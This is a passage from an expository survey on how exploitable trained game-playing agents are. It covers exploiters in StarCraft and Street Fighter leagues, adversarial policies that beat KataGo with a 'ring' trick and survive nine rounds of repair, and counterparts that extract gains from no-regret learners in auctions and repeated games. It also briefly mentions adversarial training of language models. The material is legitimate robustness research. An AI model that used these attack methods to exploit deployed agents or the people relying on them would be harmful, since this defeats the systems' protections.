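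Three professionals each played 20 games against a longer-trained version of ROA-Star, and the researchers encouraged them to look for weaknesses. AlphaStar had avoided such repeated play. ROA-Star led all three series early, but its win rate fell as the professionals learned more about it. It finished with one 12–8 win and two 10–10 draws. None of the professionals found a strategy that won reliably, but 20 games gave them little time to look for one, and the test covered only one map and one race.

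It is also possible to make the search faster by giving the exploiter access to the main agent's own judgments. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, reward an exploiter for reaching positions that its target rates as bad for itself:

exploiter's reward = game reward − α × (target's rating of its own best next move)

The number α sets how much weight the target's ratings of positions get in the exploiter's reward. Exploiters trained this way learned faster than ordinary ones in tic-tac-toe, Connect 4, a boxing game and the commercial fighting game *For Honor*. In Connect 4 the target looked only three moves ahead, so its ratings were often wrong. An exploiter that relied on them entirely learned nothing useful, but one that gave them a small weight still benefited. The method can also miss the errors an exploiter should find, because the reward discourages the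 exploiter from entering positions that the target wrongly rates as winning for itself.

### Street Fighter agents

A league can make agents much stronger while leaving them almost as easy to exploit. *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024; also a chapter of Ding's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*) compared training methods in the fighting game *Street Fighter II*, with both players using the same character. The researchers first trained an agent against the game's built-in opponent, then used it as the starting point for fictitious self-play, PSRO and an AlphaStar-style league. They then froze the best agent from each method and trained a new exploiter against it.

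The table gives separate results for agents that start on the left and right of the screen. In independent learning, two agents train against each other.

| Training method | Elo (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent only | not given | 99% / 99% |
| Independent learning | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
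| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

The left-hand league agent was rated 600 Elo points above the one from independent learning, after about 14 times as much training. Exploiters still beat it in 94% of games, compared with 96% for the independent agent. An agent playing an equilibrium strategy would lose only about half its games to them. People could also beat the agents fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks. As in the 2010 poker competition, results against other agents were a poor guide to exploitability.

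These results show that including exploiters in training doesn't ensure that an agent will be hard for a new exploiter to beat. The agents had no human games to learn from and much less training than AlphaStar, so other leagues might do better.

### What a trained exploiter can measure

A trained exploiter's average winnings, like those of local best response in poker, are only a lower bound on exploitability. An exploiter that wins proves a weakness exists, but one that fails may have had too little training or the wrong learning algorithm. The same limit applies inside a league, because the main agent faces no pressure to correct a fault that its exploiters never find.

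Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used a trained exploiter to test Solly, an agent that plays Liar's Poker. In this game, players bid on how many times a digit appears across everyone's hidden hands. In a small two-player version, Solly roughly broke even over 100 hands against leading human players, but won only 44% of 1,000 hands against the exploiter. In a three-player version, exploiters won about 1 unit per round from an early version of Solly and 0.25 from later ones. A larger exploiter network did no better. Dewey and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds on Solly's exploitability, since an ideal exploiter might find better attacks.

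Fixing the exploiter's training budget makes comparisons between agents fairer. In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) tested methods that teach an agent a model of the game so it can practice in simulation. For each finished agent, they trained ten exploiters in each seat for 3,000 updates and evaluated every exploiter over 100,000 games. They then added together the best result from each of the two seats.

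In a 13-card version of Goofspiel, a game of simultaneous bidding, this estimate was 0.168 for an agent that practiced in simulation and 0.356 for one that used the same learning algorithm without that practice. The two methods did equally well in direct matches. Holeček and Lisý warn against comparing their estimates with exact values or with estimates that used a different budget. Even with equal budgets, an agent can look safer because its faults take longer to find, and an opponent with more time might still find them.

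### Can ordinary self-play do as well?

If exploiters are expensive and miss many faults, it matters whether an agent needs them at all. Rudolph and colleagues argue that simpler methods had been dismissed too soon. A *policy gradient* method adjusts a network so that actions that led to good results become more likely. In plain self-play this can produce the usual cycles. *Magnetic mirror descent* (MMD), a policy gradient method from 2023, adds two restraints. At each update it looks for the strategy that maximizes

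average value − α × (distance from a reference strategy) − (1/η) × (distance from the current strategy)

The settings α and η control how strong the restraints are. In rock-paper-scissors, the reference strategy might be to play each move a third of the time. If an agent has drifted toward rock, one restraint moves it back toward the even mix, and the limit on each update keeps it from switching abruptly to paper. Adding such a restraint is called *regularization*. Rudolph and colleagues noticed that widely used algorithms such as PPO, the one behind the Street Fighter exploiters, already have similar features, since they reward some randomness and limit the size of updates. These algorithms may have done badly in games with hidden information because researchers used too little regularization or tuned the settings poorly.

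To test this, Rudolph and colleagues wrote fast programs to compute exact exploitability in five games, including a form of liar's dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. The games have between 6 and 27 million information sets, far more than Leduc. They compared three ordinary policy gradient methods, including MMD and PPO, with neural fictitious self-play, PSRO, a method based on CFR, and *regularized Nash dynamics*, a more specialized form of regularization. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method in every game, then ran the best five again with new random starts. The study took 7,000 training runs.

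The ordinary policy gradient methods did best overall, both in exploitability and in direct matches. Neural fictitious self-play came close in a few cases. PSRO did poorly in most of the games, although it sometimes found an exact equilibrium in one version of Hex. One likely reason for its poor results is that each new member of a PSRO population requires a whole reinforcement learning run, while self-play improves the agent continuously.

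Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited. Four of the five games are similar. They tested only the original versions of PSRO and neural fictitious self-play, though dozens of variants exist, and they stopped every run after 10 million steps, when preliminary tests suggested that all the methods were still improving. They did not test an AlphaStar-style league.

Regularization can also keep exploitability from falling to zero. Holeček and Lisý note that MMD with a fixed reference strategy is only guaranteed to approach a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which players favor better actions but still make mistakes. Regularized Nash dynamics avoids this problem in theory by periodically replacing the reference strategy with the agent's current one, but it usually did worse than MMD in Rudolph and colleagues' tests.

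These findings are compatible with AlphaStar's. Its agents already used a policy gradient method with a penalty for departing from human play, so the league experiments measured what exploiters add to regularized training. New strategies are also unusually hard to discover in StarCraft, whereas in tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, an agent that sometimes plays at random will find most of the important strategies by itself. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a StarCraft agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries air units, it will use them badly and lose, and it is very unlikely to stumble on the thousands of correct actions needed to make them work. An exploiter that specializes in air units can learn to use them separately and then force the main agent to respond.

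However, regularized self-play can also work in large games. In Stratego, a board game in which players hide the ranks of their pieces, an agent trained with regularized Nash dynamics reached human level in 2022. Holeček and Lisý report that a more recent agent, trained with MMD, is superhuman. Neither result puts an upper limit on what a dedicated exploiter could win against these agents.

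## Why do repaired Go programs keep losing to new attackers?

An agent trained in a league has practiced against many exploiters, but somebody can always train another one afterward. Since 2022, researchers have repeatedly attacked KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human, and others have tried to repair it. The repaired versions beat the attackers they trained against but lose to new ones, which usually use small variations on the same trick.

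KataGo's developer, David Wu, trained it mainly by self-play. Its neural network takes a position and outputs promising moves and an estimate of who is winning. Before choosing a move, the program tries possible continuations and uses the network to rate the positions they lead to. Go programmers measure this search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move. With one visit, KataGo plays the network's first choice. A version from December 2023 is superhuman with 64 visits, and researchers often test it with thousands.

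### How a weak player beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker against a frozen copy of the strongest KataGo network of June 2022. The attacker started from a random network and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it looked for moves that would beat this opponent specifically. It first played weak early versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as its win rate rose.

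The first successful attacker exploited the rules by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the result was still open and trained a second attacker. The second attacker won over 97% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits and 72% against KataGo with ten million. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

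Amateurs can beat the same attacker, which plays Go badly and wins only because KataGo makes a specific mistake. Two perfect players who alternated colors would each win half their games, so the attacker's 97% win rate over both colors means KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50. Wang and colleagues note that nobody can compute the exact figure in a game with about 10^172 positions.

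In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside it, as an amateur would, but it mistakenly rates the ring as safe and plays elsewhere until it is too late. Losing so many stones at once usually loses the game. Human experts have learned the method and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help.

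In Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says nobody is entirely sure why networks misjudge these rings. He suspects they rely on shortcuts that work for ordinary groups. For example, a group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. Players can usually tell whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two or more of them, the eye is false, because the opponent can eventually cut apart the stones around it. In a ring, however, those stones may be connected around the far side, which makes the eye real. A program using this shortcut would give up on a safe ring, whereas the attack relies on a program believing that a doomed ring is safe. The example still shows how a rule can be right for almost every group but wrong for rings, which are rare in self-play.

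### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-made positions with rings in them, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This cut the original attacker's win rate to zero. But the attacker started winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further against a repaired network from May 2023.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued the contest with later networks. They report that further training restored the attacker's win rate from 0% to 92%, but they do not say how many visits KataGo had in those games. The number matters a great deal, as these results show:

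| KataGo network | Attacker | Attacker's wins, 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins, 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repairs | Original | 97% | not given |
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 47% | not given |
| December 2023 | May 2023 attacker, trained further | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | May 2023 attacker, trained further in a separate run | 75% | 56% |

Between the last two tests, Wu added positions from Tseng and colleagues' attacks to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the attacker that had won 65% of its games was winning 3%. The next attacker, which made a larger, oblong ring, needed 293 GPU-days of extra training (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day). That is less than 1% of the computation used to train KataGo, or 9% if the training of the earlier attackers it was built from is included.

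Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't involve rings. They took a version of the original attacker saved before it learned the ring trick and trained it against the December 2023 network. It learned to set up a position where KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture, so a group that KataGo had nearly captured survives. This attacker won 91% of its games when KataGo had 512 visits, but a smaller share when KataGo had more. After Wu added examples of this attack to KataGo's training, the attacker won none of 200 games.

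### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Wu's hand-made positions were a tiny part of KataGo's training, so Tseng and colleagues also tried a more intensive repair. They trained the June 2022 network further, with 18% of its games against the original attacker and the rest against itself, until its results against the attacker stopped improving. Then they froze the defender and trained the attacker further against it. They repeated this for nine rounds.

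With 256 visits, each defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it was training with, but few reached 100%, even against such a weak player. The defenders also kept beating attackers from earlier rounds, probably because those games stayed in their training data. Later attackers could beat earlier defenders. The contest therefore did not go in circles, as self-play can in rock-paper-scissors.

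Tseng and colleagues tested the final defender against three attackers it had not faced in training. One was the attacker from the ninth round, trained after the defender was finished. They trained the other two without access to any of the intermediate defenders. The "atari" attacker, named for its tendency to leave its own stones one move from capture, started from the early version that didn't yet use the ring trick. The "stall" attacker, which opens by passing several times, started from the original attacker.

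| Attacker | Training compute, as a share of the defender's | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth round | 26% | not given | 59% | 42% |
| Atari | just under 5% | 81% | 4% | not given |
| Stall | 9% | 91% | 5% | not given |

All three won with rings. They and the attackers from earlier rounds differ mainly in details such as the size of the ring and the shape of the group inside. The atari attacker, for instance, gets the defender to build part of its ring from pairs of stones that are normally hard to separate, then threatens to separate them. The defender protects the link when it should be capturing stones, and loses the whole ring. A person who knows how to answer one of these attacks can answer nearly all of them.

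The 5% figure makes the defense look weaker than it was, because most of the defender's compute went into learning Go. The nine rounds of defense, including the eight attackers they required, took about 4,400 GPU-days, and the atari attacker took 1,401, or roughly a third as much. The repair also made the defender harder to beat when it searched more, since the atari and stall attackers made little progress at 4,096 visits. But the ninth-round attacker won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, so the defender still had a serious weakness that the other two had not found.

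### Changing the network

Most Go programs use convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighboring points. Information needs many layers to cross the board, so such a network might judge a group by its local features and miss that it forms a ring. A transformer can relate distant points within a single layer. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a transformer from scratch by self-play. It reached about the level of the best human professionals with 32,768 visits.

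The original attacker won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78%, even though the transformer now had 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained a convolutional network in the same way for comparison. Self-play made both networks stronger at ordinary Go but easier to beat with the ring attack.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, October 2024) reports a more encouraging result, but the jump from 2.5% to 78% is a reason to treat it with caution. The paper tests a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers and was trained on a million human games. The original attacker played it from 24 positions that already contained rings and won 24% of 720 games, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional network. The mixed network clearly judges rings better,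 but Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against it, and the other repairs failed against newly trained attackers.

KataGo's main training run now uses transformers, according to a September 2026 update from KataGo. The 2024 experiment gives little reason to expect that this change alone will protect it, though the new networks may judge rings better for other reasons, such as longer training.

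### Why the repairs don't carry over

Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play. A program that trains only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots. If the network rates a ring of stones as safe, neither side has a reason to attack it, so the games rarely expose the mistake.

Counterfactual regret minimization with a table would not have this problem. Both Go players see the whole board, so each position would have its own regret totals, and one player would learn to attack the ring while the other learned to defend it. Such a table is impossible for Go, which has far more positions than the 10^13 information sets that Cepheus handled. A network has to estimate the value of most positions from others it treats as similar, much as a poker abstraction puts different hands in one bucket, though no one chooses which positions the network groups together.

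This explains why KataGo had the fault, but not why thousands of examples failed to remove it. The most direct explanation is that the defenders generalized poorly. They saw many rings in training and still misjudged new ones that look much the same to people. Wu says the added examples corrected the vast majority of the positions KataGo used to misjudge, but there are too many possible combinations to cover. Rings differ in size, the eyes they contain, how many empty points each group has left, and whether other groups are involved. He considers the underlying problem "still unsolved".

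An attacker needs only one kind of ring that the defender misjudges and that it can produce reliably, and it can practice until it finds one. A repair that corrects the defender's judgment of 99% of ring positions may therefore leave exploitability almost unchanged, though it may make the search harder. Tseng and colleagues noticed that their attacker against the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, and they suspect that the repairs had left the attacker fewer options. Omohundro expected competition to fix only the faults that competitors were exploiting at the time. In KataGo, it fixed particular versions of a fault but not the underlying fault.

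The attackers' lack of variety made this worse. Each of the nine attackers continued from the one before and settled on a single version of the trick, so the defender faced only a handful of examples of what could go wrong. An attacker's starting point also seems to matter, since the attack that didn't use rings came from a version that had not yet learned to use them.

Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes a way to search for many faults at once in TiZero, an agent that plays a football video game. The method divides the field into 160 zones by ball position. For each zone, it stores the situations where TiZero does worst compared with several reference agents, and it keeps altering them to find worse ones. A similar search in Go could sort attacks by the size of the ring and the shape of the group inside it, so that the defender would train against all of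 them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that population methods such as PSRO might also find and remove the ring attack, but they did not test this. Training attackers and defenders together has worked better with language models. In *GPT-Red* (2026), the defenders became steadily more resistant to attacks held out of training, although that is an easier test than facing a new attacker trained against the finished model.

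More computing power would have allowed more rounds. Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues spent 282 GPU-days training defenders and 5,114 training attackers, about 18 times as much. Three of the attackers progressed slowly and never became strong, so the next defender had little to learn from them. Because defending against a known attack takes little compute, the researchers think a defender might become fully robust if it trained against a large enough collection of attacks. But limited compute can't be the whole explanation, because more self-play made both of their own networks more vulnerable. A person needs to see only a few rings to understand the danger. If the networks generalized that well, a few GPU-days of defense might have been enough, and the compute needed to find new attacks would hardly have mattered.

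## Can a strategic counterpart exploit an agent that learns without regret?

A *no-regret* learner's average regret per round shrinks toward zero, whatever its counterpart does. This protects the learner much less when both sides can gain, as a buyer and a seller can, than in poker, StarCraft and Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A counterpart who knows how the agent learns can still take most of the gains from trade.

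### The Stackelberg value

Suppose two people can share a dollar. The first offers the second some number of cents, at least one, and the second has already decided on the smallest offer to accept. If the offer is too low, neither gets anything. If the first offers 50 cents and the second insists on at least 50, they are in a Nash equilibrium, since neither gains by changing only their own strategy. They are also in equilibrium if the first offers one cent and the second accepts anything. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game against every opponent, but in this game someone who insists on 50 cents gets nothing from a counterpart who keeps offering one cent.

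Researchers therefore measure exploitation against a different baseline, the *Stackelberg value*. This is the most the counterpart can earn per round by publicly committing to a strategy, given that the learner then plays a best response. If the learner has several best responses, it is assumed to choose the one that is best for the counterpart. In the dollar game the Stackelberg value is 99 cents, because the counterpart can commit to offering one cent. In a zero-sum game the Stackelberg value equals the ordinary value of the game.

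Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under a mild condition on the game, a counterpart can earn almost the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. The counterpart keeps playing the committed strategy, and the learner eventually finds its best response. In the dollar game, a no-regret learner will come to accept one cent, which is consistent, since a cent is better than nothing. A counterpart who changes strategy over time can sometimes earn more than the Stackelberg value.

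### Selling to a buyer who learns

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers one item per round to a buyer whose value for it varies at random. In the paper's example, the item is worth 25 cents in half of the rounds, 50 cents in a quarter and $1 in a quarter, for an average of 50 cents. A fixed price of 25 cents, 50 cents or $1 earns the seller an average of 25 cents per round, and no other fixed price earns more.

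The buyer uses a *mean-based* algorithm, which almost always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far. Several standard no-regret algorithms work this way, including multiplicative weights, which raises the probability of actions that have had high payoffs. The buyer keeps separate totals for each value the item might have.

In each round the buyer can take or decline the item. The seller gives it away during the first half of the game and charges $1 during the second half.

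| Item's value to the buyer | First half (free) | Second half ($1) | Buyer's average profit at this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | Takes it, gaining 25 cents | Takes it at a loss of 75 cents until two thirds of the game has passed, then declines | 0 |
| 50 cents | Takes it, gaining 50 cents | Takes it at a loss of 50 cents until the end | 0 |
| $1 | Takes it, gaining $1 | Takes it and breaks even | 50 cents |

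The free rounds give "take it" such a good record that the buyer keeps choosing it long after it starts losing money. The buyer pays $1 in every round for a sixth of the game, then in half the rounds of the last third. The seller therefore averages 33 cents per round instead of 25.

Yet the buyer has no regret. When the item is worth 50 cents, always taking it and always declining it would both have earned zero overall. Unlike the victim of a money pump, the buyer also ends up no worse off than if it had stayed away, because the seller's early gifts cover the buyer's later losses.

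The seller can collect almost the full 50 cents by offering more options and timing each option's switch from free to expensive separately. The same schedule works for any distribution of values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to several competing buyers, and *Prior-Free Dynamic Auctions with Low Regret Buyers* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extends it to a buyer whose values an adversary chooses.

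These auctions are unnatural because they work only if the buyer will bid more than the item is worth to it. Against a buyer who never overbids, the seller can still beat a fixed price, though by less. In the same example, the seller can accept only bids of 50 cents for the first third of the game and then accept 25 cents as well. When the item is worth $1, the buyer keeps bidding 50 cents to the end, because that bid has the higher total payoff so far. The seller averages 29 cents.

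Braverman and colleagues cite evidence that most advertisers on Bing bid in a way consistent with no-regret learning, and they note that search engines rarely publish how they set minimum prices. These facts make the problem realistic, but they aren't evidence that any search engine exploits bidders in this way. A buyer may keep paying $1 for something worth 50 cents because it has no way to know whether the high price is permanent or temporary.

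### A small game, phase by phase

The same kind of exploitation is possible without an auction or random values. In a game from Deng and colleagues, the counterpart picks a row and the learner picks a column. The counterpart's payoff comes first in each cell. (The 0.02 stands for any small positive number.)

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.02 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

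The counterpart would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the counterpart commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the counterpart loses 2. If the counterpart plays Bottom half the time or less, it can't average more than 0 against any column. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the learner always chooses the column that would have earned it the most so far, breaking ties in the counterpart's favor. The counterpart plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500.

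| Rounds | Counterpart | Learner | Column totals afterward (Left, Middle, Right) | Counterpart earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 10, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–510 | Bottom | Left | 0, −490, 0 | 0 |
| 511–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −490, 0, 0 | 980 |

The first phase earns the counterpart nothing, but it leaves Middle with a very low total payoff for the learner. Middle is the learner's best response to Bottom, yet its total takes 500 rounds of Bottom to recover. During those rounds the learner plays Right, and the counterpart averages 0.98 per round over the whole game. The counterpart must stop there, because the learner would soon switch to Middle if it kept playing Bottom.

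The learner earns 0 in total. Always playing Middle or always playing Right would also have earned 0, so its regret is zero. (Always following the leader is not a no-regret algorithm in general. Hartline shows that every deterministic algorithm has high regret against some opponent. But multiplicative weights, which is random, behaves in nearly the same way here when the game is long.)

### Why swap regret limits the counterpart

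In the last 490 rounds, the learner would have earned 490 more by playing Middle instead of Right. Ordinary regret doesn't include this missed gain because it compares the learner's play only with playing one action from the beginning, and Middle would have lost 500 during the first phase. Swap regret allows a separate replacement for each action, so the learner's swap regret is 490.

Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's average swap regret shrinks to zero, no counterpart can earn more than the Stackelberg value per round in the long run. To prove this, they group the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played Right, for example, the frequencies with which the counterpart played each row form a mixed strategy.

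If Right is a best response to that mixed strategy, the counterpart could have earned the same average by committing to it in advance. The Stackelberg value is the most any commitment can earn, so the counterpart's average in these rounds can't exceed it. If Right is not a best response, the learner would have gained by replacing it throughout these rounds. Low swap regret limits such gains, so such rounds make up a vanishing share of the game. The same reasoning applies to every other action. In the 1,000-round game, the counterpart always played Bottom against Right, and the best response to Bottom is Middle, so nearly half of the rounds broke the condition.

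The example needs three columns because a learner with only two actions gets this protection from low ordinary regret. Exchanging the two actions in every round gains exactly the sum of what always playing the first and always playing the second would gain. So if neither fixed action would have done much better, no swap would have either.

A learner takes longer to achieve low swap regret when it has many actions. A construction by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour runs one copy of an ordinary no-regret algorithm for each action. With N actions, its bound on total swap regret after T rounds grows with √(T × N × log N), compared with √(T × log N) for ordinary regret. A learner with 100 actions would need about 100 times as many rounds to guarantee the same average regret per round for swap regret as for ordinary regret.

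No property weaker than low swap regret would protect a learner in every game. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, show that if an algorithm has a swap regret of R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which a counterpart can earn a total of R/2 more than the Stackelberg value. In this game, the counterpart's payoff is half of what the learner would gain from the best swap. A learner who plays a best response has nothing to gain from swapping, so the Stackelberg value is at most zero. But a counterpart who reproduces the original sequence of payoffs earns R/2. The counterpart's payoffs are like those of the observer in Nau and McCardle's argument, who takes bets on the actions a player has rejected.

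The quantity that training reduces therefore determines which kinds of exploitation remain, because even heavy losses to an exploiter create no pressure to change if that quantity doesn't include them. At the end of the 1,000-round game, the learner's regret is zero, so an algorithm designed only to reduce regret has nothing left to correct. If the two started again from scratch, the counterpart could exploit the learner in the same way.

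When players' swap regret vanishes, their joint play approaches a correlated equilibrium. Hartline explains that vanishing ordinary regret leads only to a *coarse* correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by switching to one fixed action throughout. But low swap regret doesn't guarantee a learner a fair share of the gains. In the dollar game, a learner who accepts one cent every round has no swap regret.

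### Private information and several learners

Because the buyer in the auction example had only two options, to take the item or decline it, having no regret at each of its three values meant it had no swap regret either. The seller still earned 33 cents instead of 25. Keeping swap regret low separately for each value does not prevent this, because the buyer's behavior at one value is never compared with its behavior at another. When the item was worth 50 cents, the buyer would have averaged a profit of about 17 cents instead of zero if it had acted as though the item were worth 25 and stopped buying after two thirds of the game.

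Braverman and colleagues give an algorithm that guarantees the buyer low regret relative both to each fixed bid and to behaving as it would if its value were any lower. In the long run, a seller facing this buyer can earn no more than by charging the best fixed price.

Mansour and colleagues generalize the idea with *polytope swap regret*, which treats a complete plan for every value the buyer might have as a single action. In the last third of the auction, the buyer's plan was to buy when the item was worth 50 cents or $1 to them and decline when it was worth 25 cents. Replacing it with a plan to buy only at a value of $1 would have saved 50 cents in a quarter of those rounds, or about 4 cents per round over the whole game. If a learner mixes several plans, more than one mixture may produce the same behavior, and the definition uses the one with the least regret.

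Low polytope swap regret limits the counterpart to the Stackelberg value in every game of this kind. Mansour and colleagues left open whether it was also necessary. *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (Rubinstein and Zhao, 2024) proves that it is, as long as none of the learner's possible values is vanishingly rare. The requirement is computationally demanding, because the known general algorithm takes longer the more plans the learner has, and a buyer with ten possible bids and ten possible values has ten billion.

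These necessity results show that a learner is exploitable in some game, which may not be the one it plays. Rubinstein and Zhao find that in a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, a rival bidder can't exploit a mean-based learner whose value for the item is fixed and public. The rival can sometimes exploit the learner when that value is private and varies.

A strategic counterpart can exploit several learners together even if each would be safe alone. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, imagine an online marketplace whose owner wants to profit from the sellers' pricing algorithms. They prove that the owner may gain by changing its behavior over time even if every seller has no swap regret. The sellers don't communicate, but their choices can become correlated because they react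 to the same history.

Collina and colleagues also construct algorithms that prevent this when all the sellers use them, but the algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium of a specially built game each round. The researchers prove that any general solution faces this kind of difficulty, and computer scientists believe that no efficient method can find equilibria in all games.

### How much can a counterpart win in a zero-sum game?

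In a zero-sum game worth v per round to the counterpart, the counterpart can earn at least T × v over T rounds by playing an equilibrium strategy, and at most T × v plus the learner's total regret. A good learner's total regret, like that of regret matching, grows only in proportion to √T, so the most the counterpart can earn above v per round shrinks toward zero as T grows. In *No Coin Left Behind*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) ask how close a counterpart can get to this upper limit if it knows the payoffs and the learner's algorithm.

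They study a family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights. The learner plays the strategy that maximizes

η × (total payoff so far) − (penalty for a lopsided strategy)

The step size η controls how strongly the learner reacts to past results. If η is small, the learner is slow to abandon bad actions, and a counterpart can play an equilibrium strategy and profit until the learner has given them up. The total profit is proportional to the number of bad actions divided by η. In rock-paper-scissors the profit is zero, because every move does equally well against the equilibrium mix.

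The counterpart can also profit from the learner's adjustments. Suppose a kicker takes repeated penalties, winning 1 for a goal and losing 1 for a save, against a goalkeeper who uses multiplicative weights with η = 0.1. When diving left and diving right would have earned the same total so far, the goalkeeper chooses each half the time, and a kick to the left earns the kicker 0 on average. After that kick, diving left has the higher total, so the goalkeeper dives left with 55% probability on the next one. The kicker then shoots right and earns 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 on average. This makes the totals equal again, so the kicker can repeat the pattern and gain about η/2 per kick.

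Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that most randomly generated games have such an alternating strategy, with a total gain proportional to η × T. A random ten-by-ten game has one with probability at least about 99%, but the guaranteed gain is less than a trillionth of η × T, so the theorem doesn't show that the gain is large.

A smaller η reduces the gain from alternation but makes the learner slower to abandon bad actions. The best compromise is an η of about 1/√T, which leaves a surplus proportional to √T. This matches the upper limit from regret up to a constant factor, so a tighter analysis could lower the limit by at most a constant factor. Over 10,000 penalties, η would be 0.01 and alternation would earn the kicker about 50 in total, or 0.005 per kick.

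Real learners often work from noisy estimates of their payoffs and reduce their step size as they go. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies learners with both features. Against multiplicative weights and some similar algorithms, a counterpart who plays one fixed strategy can gain only a constant amount, however long the game lasts. A counterpart who alternates between strategies can still exploit the learner as long as it keeps responding to small changes in the payoff totals.

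They also describe a method that applies when several actions are equally good against the counterpart's equilibrium strategy. The noise and the penalty then determine how the learner divides its play among those actions, and this division may not be an equilibrium strategy. If it isn't, the counterpart can shift toward a strategy that beats it, but only slightly, so that the learner's play hardly changes. If the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds so far, either method can still earn a surplus on the order of √T over T rounds when its conditions hold.

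Noise protects the goalkeeper more if errors accumulate while the step size shrinks slowly. The errors then outweigh the real results, so the goalkeeper almost always dives to whichever side they favor, and one more kick hardly changes the next dive. With a step size proportional to 1/t^(1/4), alternation against a noiseless goalkeeper would gain on the order of T^(3/4), or about 32,000 over a million kicks, ignoring constant factors. With accumulating noise, no sequence of kicks planned in advance can gain more than the order of √T, or about 1,000. This protection depends on the kicker not knowing which side the errors favor, since a kicker who could watch the dives would shoot to the other side.

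## Do trading and negotiation agents trained against opponents resist exploitation?

The buyer in the auction example follows a simple mathematical rule, so researchers can prove how much a seller could take from it. Agents that might trade or negotiate on someone's behalf are usually neural networks, so researchers have to study their deals or train an exploiter against them to learn how exploitable they are. Few researchers have trained an exploiter. The clearest example comes from a simulated financial market.

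### Market makers in a hostile market

A *market maker* continually offers to buy an asset slightly below its current price and to sell it slightly above. If it buys at $99.30 and sells at $100.70, it keeps the difference of $1.40, called the *spread*. The main risk is that it buys more than it sells and the price then falls.

Spooner and Savani (2020), in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, turned a standard model of this business into a zero-sum game with 200 steps. At each step the market maker chooses its two prices, and an adversary sets three features of the market within fixed limits:

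- the drift b, between −5 and 5, which is how far the price tends to move over a whole game;
- the rate A at which orders arrive, between 105 and 175;
- the number k, between 1.125 and 1.875, which controls how quickly orders dry up as the market maker's prices get worse.

An offer δ away from the current price attracts trades at a rate of A × e^(−kδ). Under ordinary conditions (b = 0, A = 140 and k = 1.5), an offer 0.7 away from the price has about a one in four chance of trading at each step. The market maker's payoff is the change in its total wealth, including the asset it holds, and the adversary's payoff is the negative of that.

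The adversary can see how much the market maker holds. When it controlled only the drift, it learned to push the price down as hard as possible whenever the market maker owned some of the asset, and up whenever the market maker had sold more than it owned. A market maker that held ten units for a whole game would lose 50 this way, out of a usual profit of about 67.

Spooner and Savani trained market makers in six kinds of market and tested them all under ordinary conditions:

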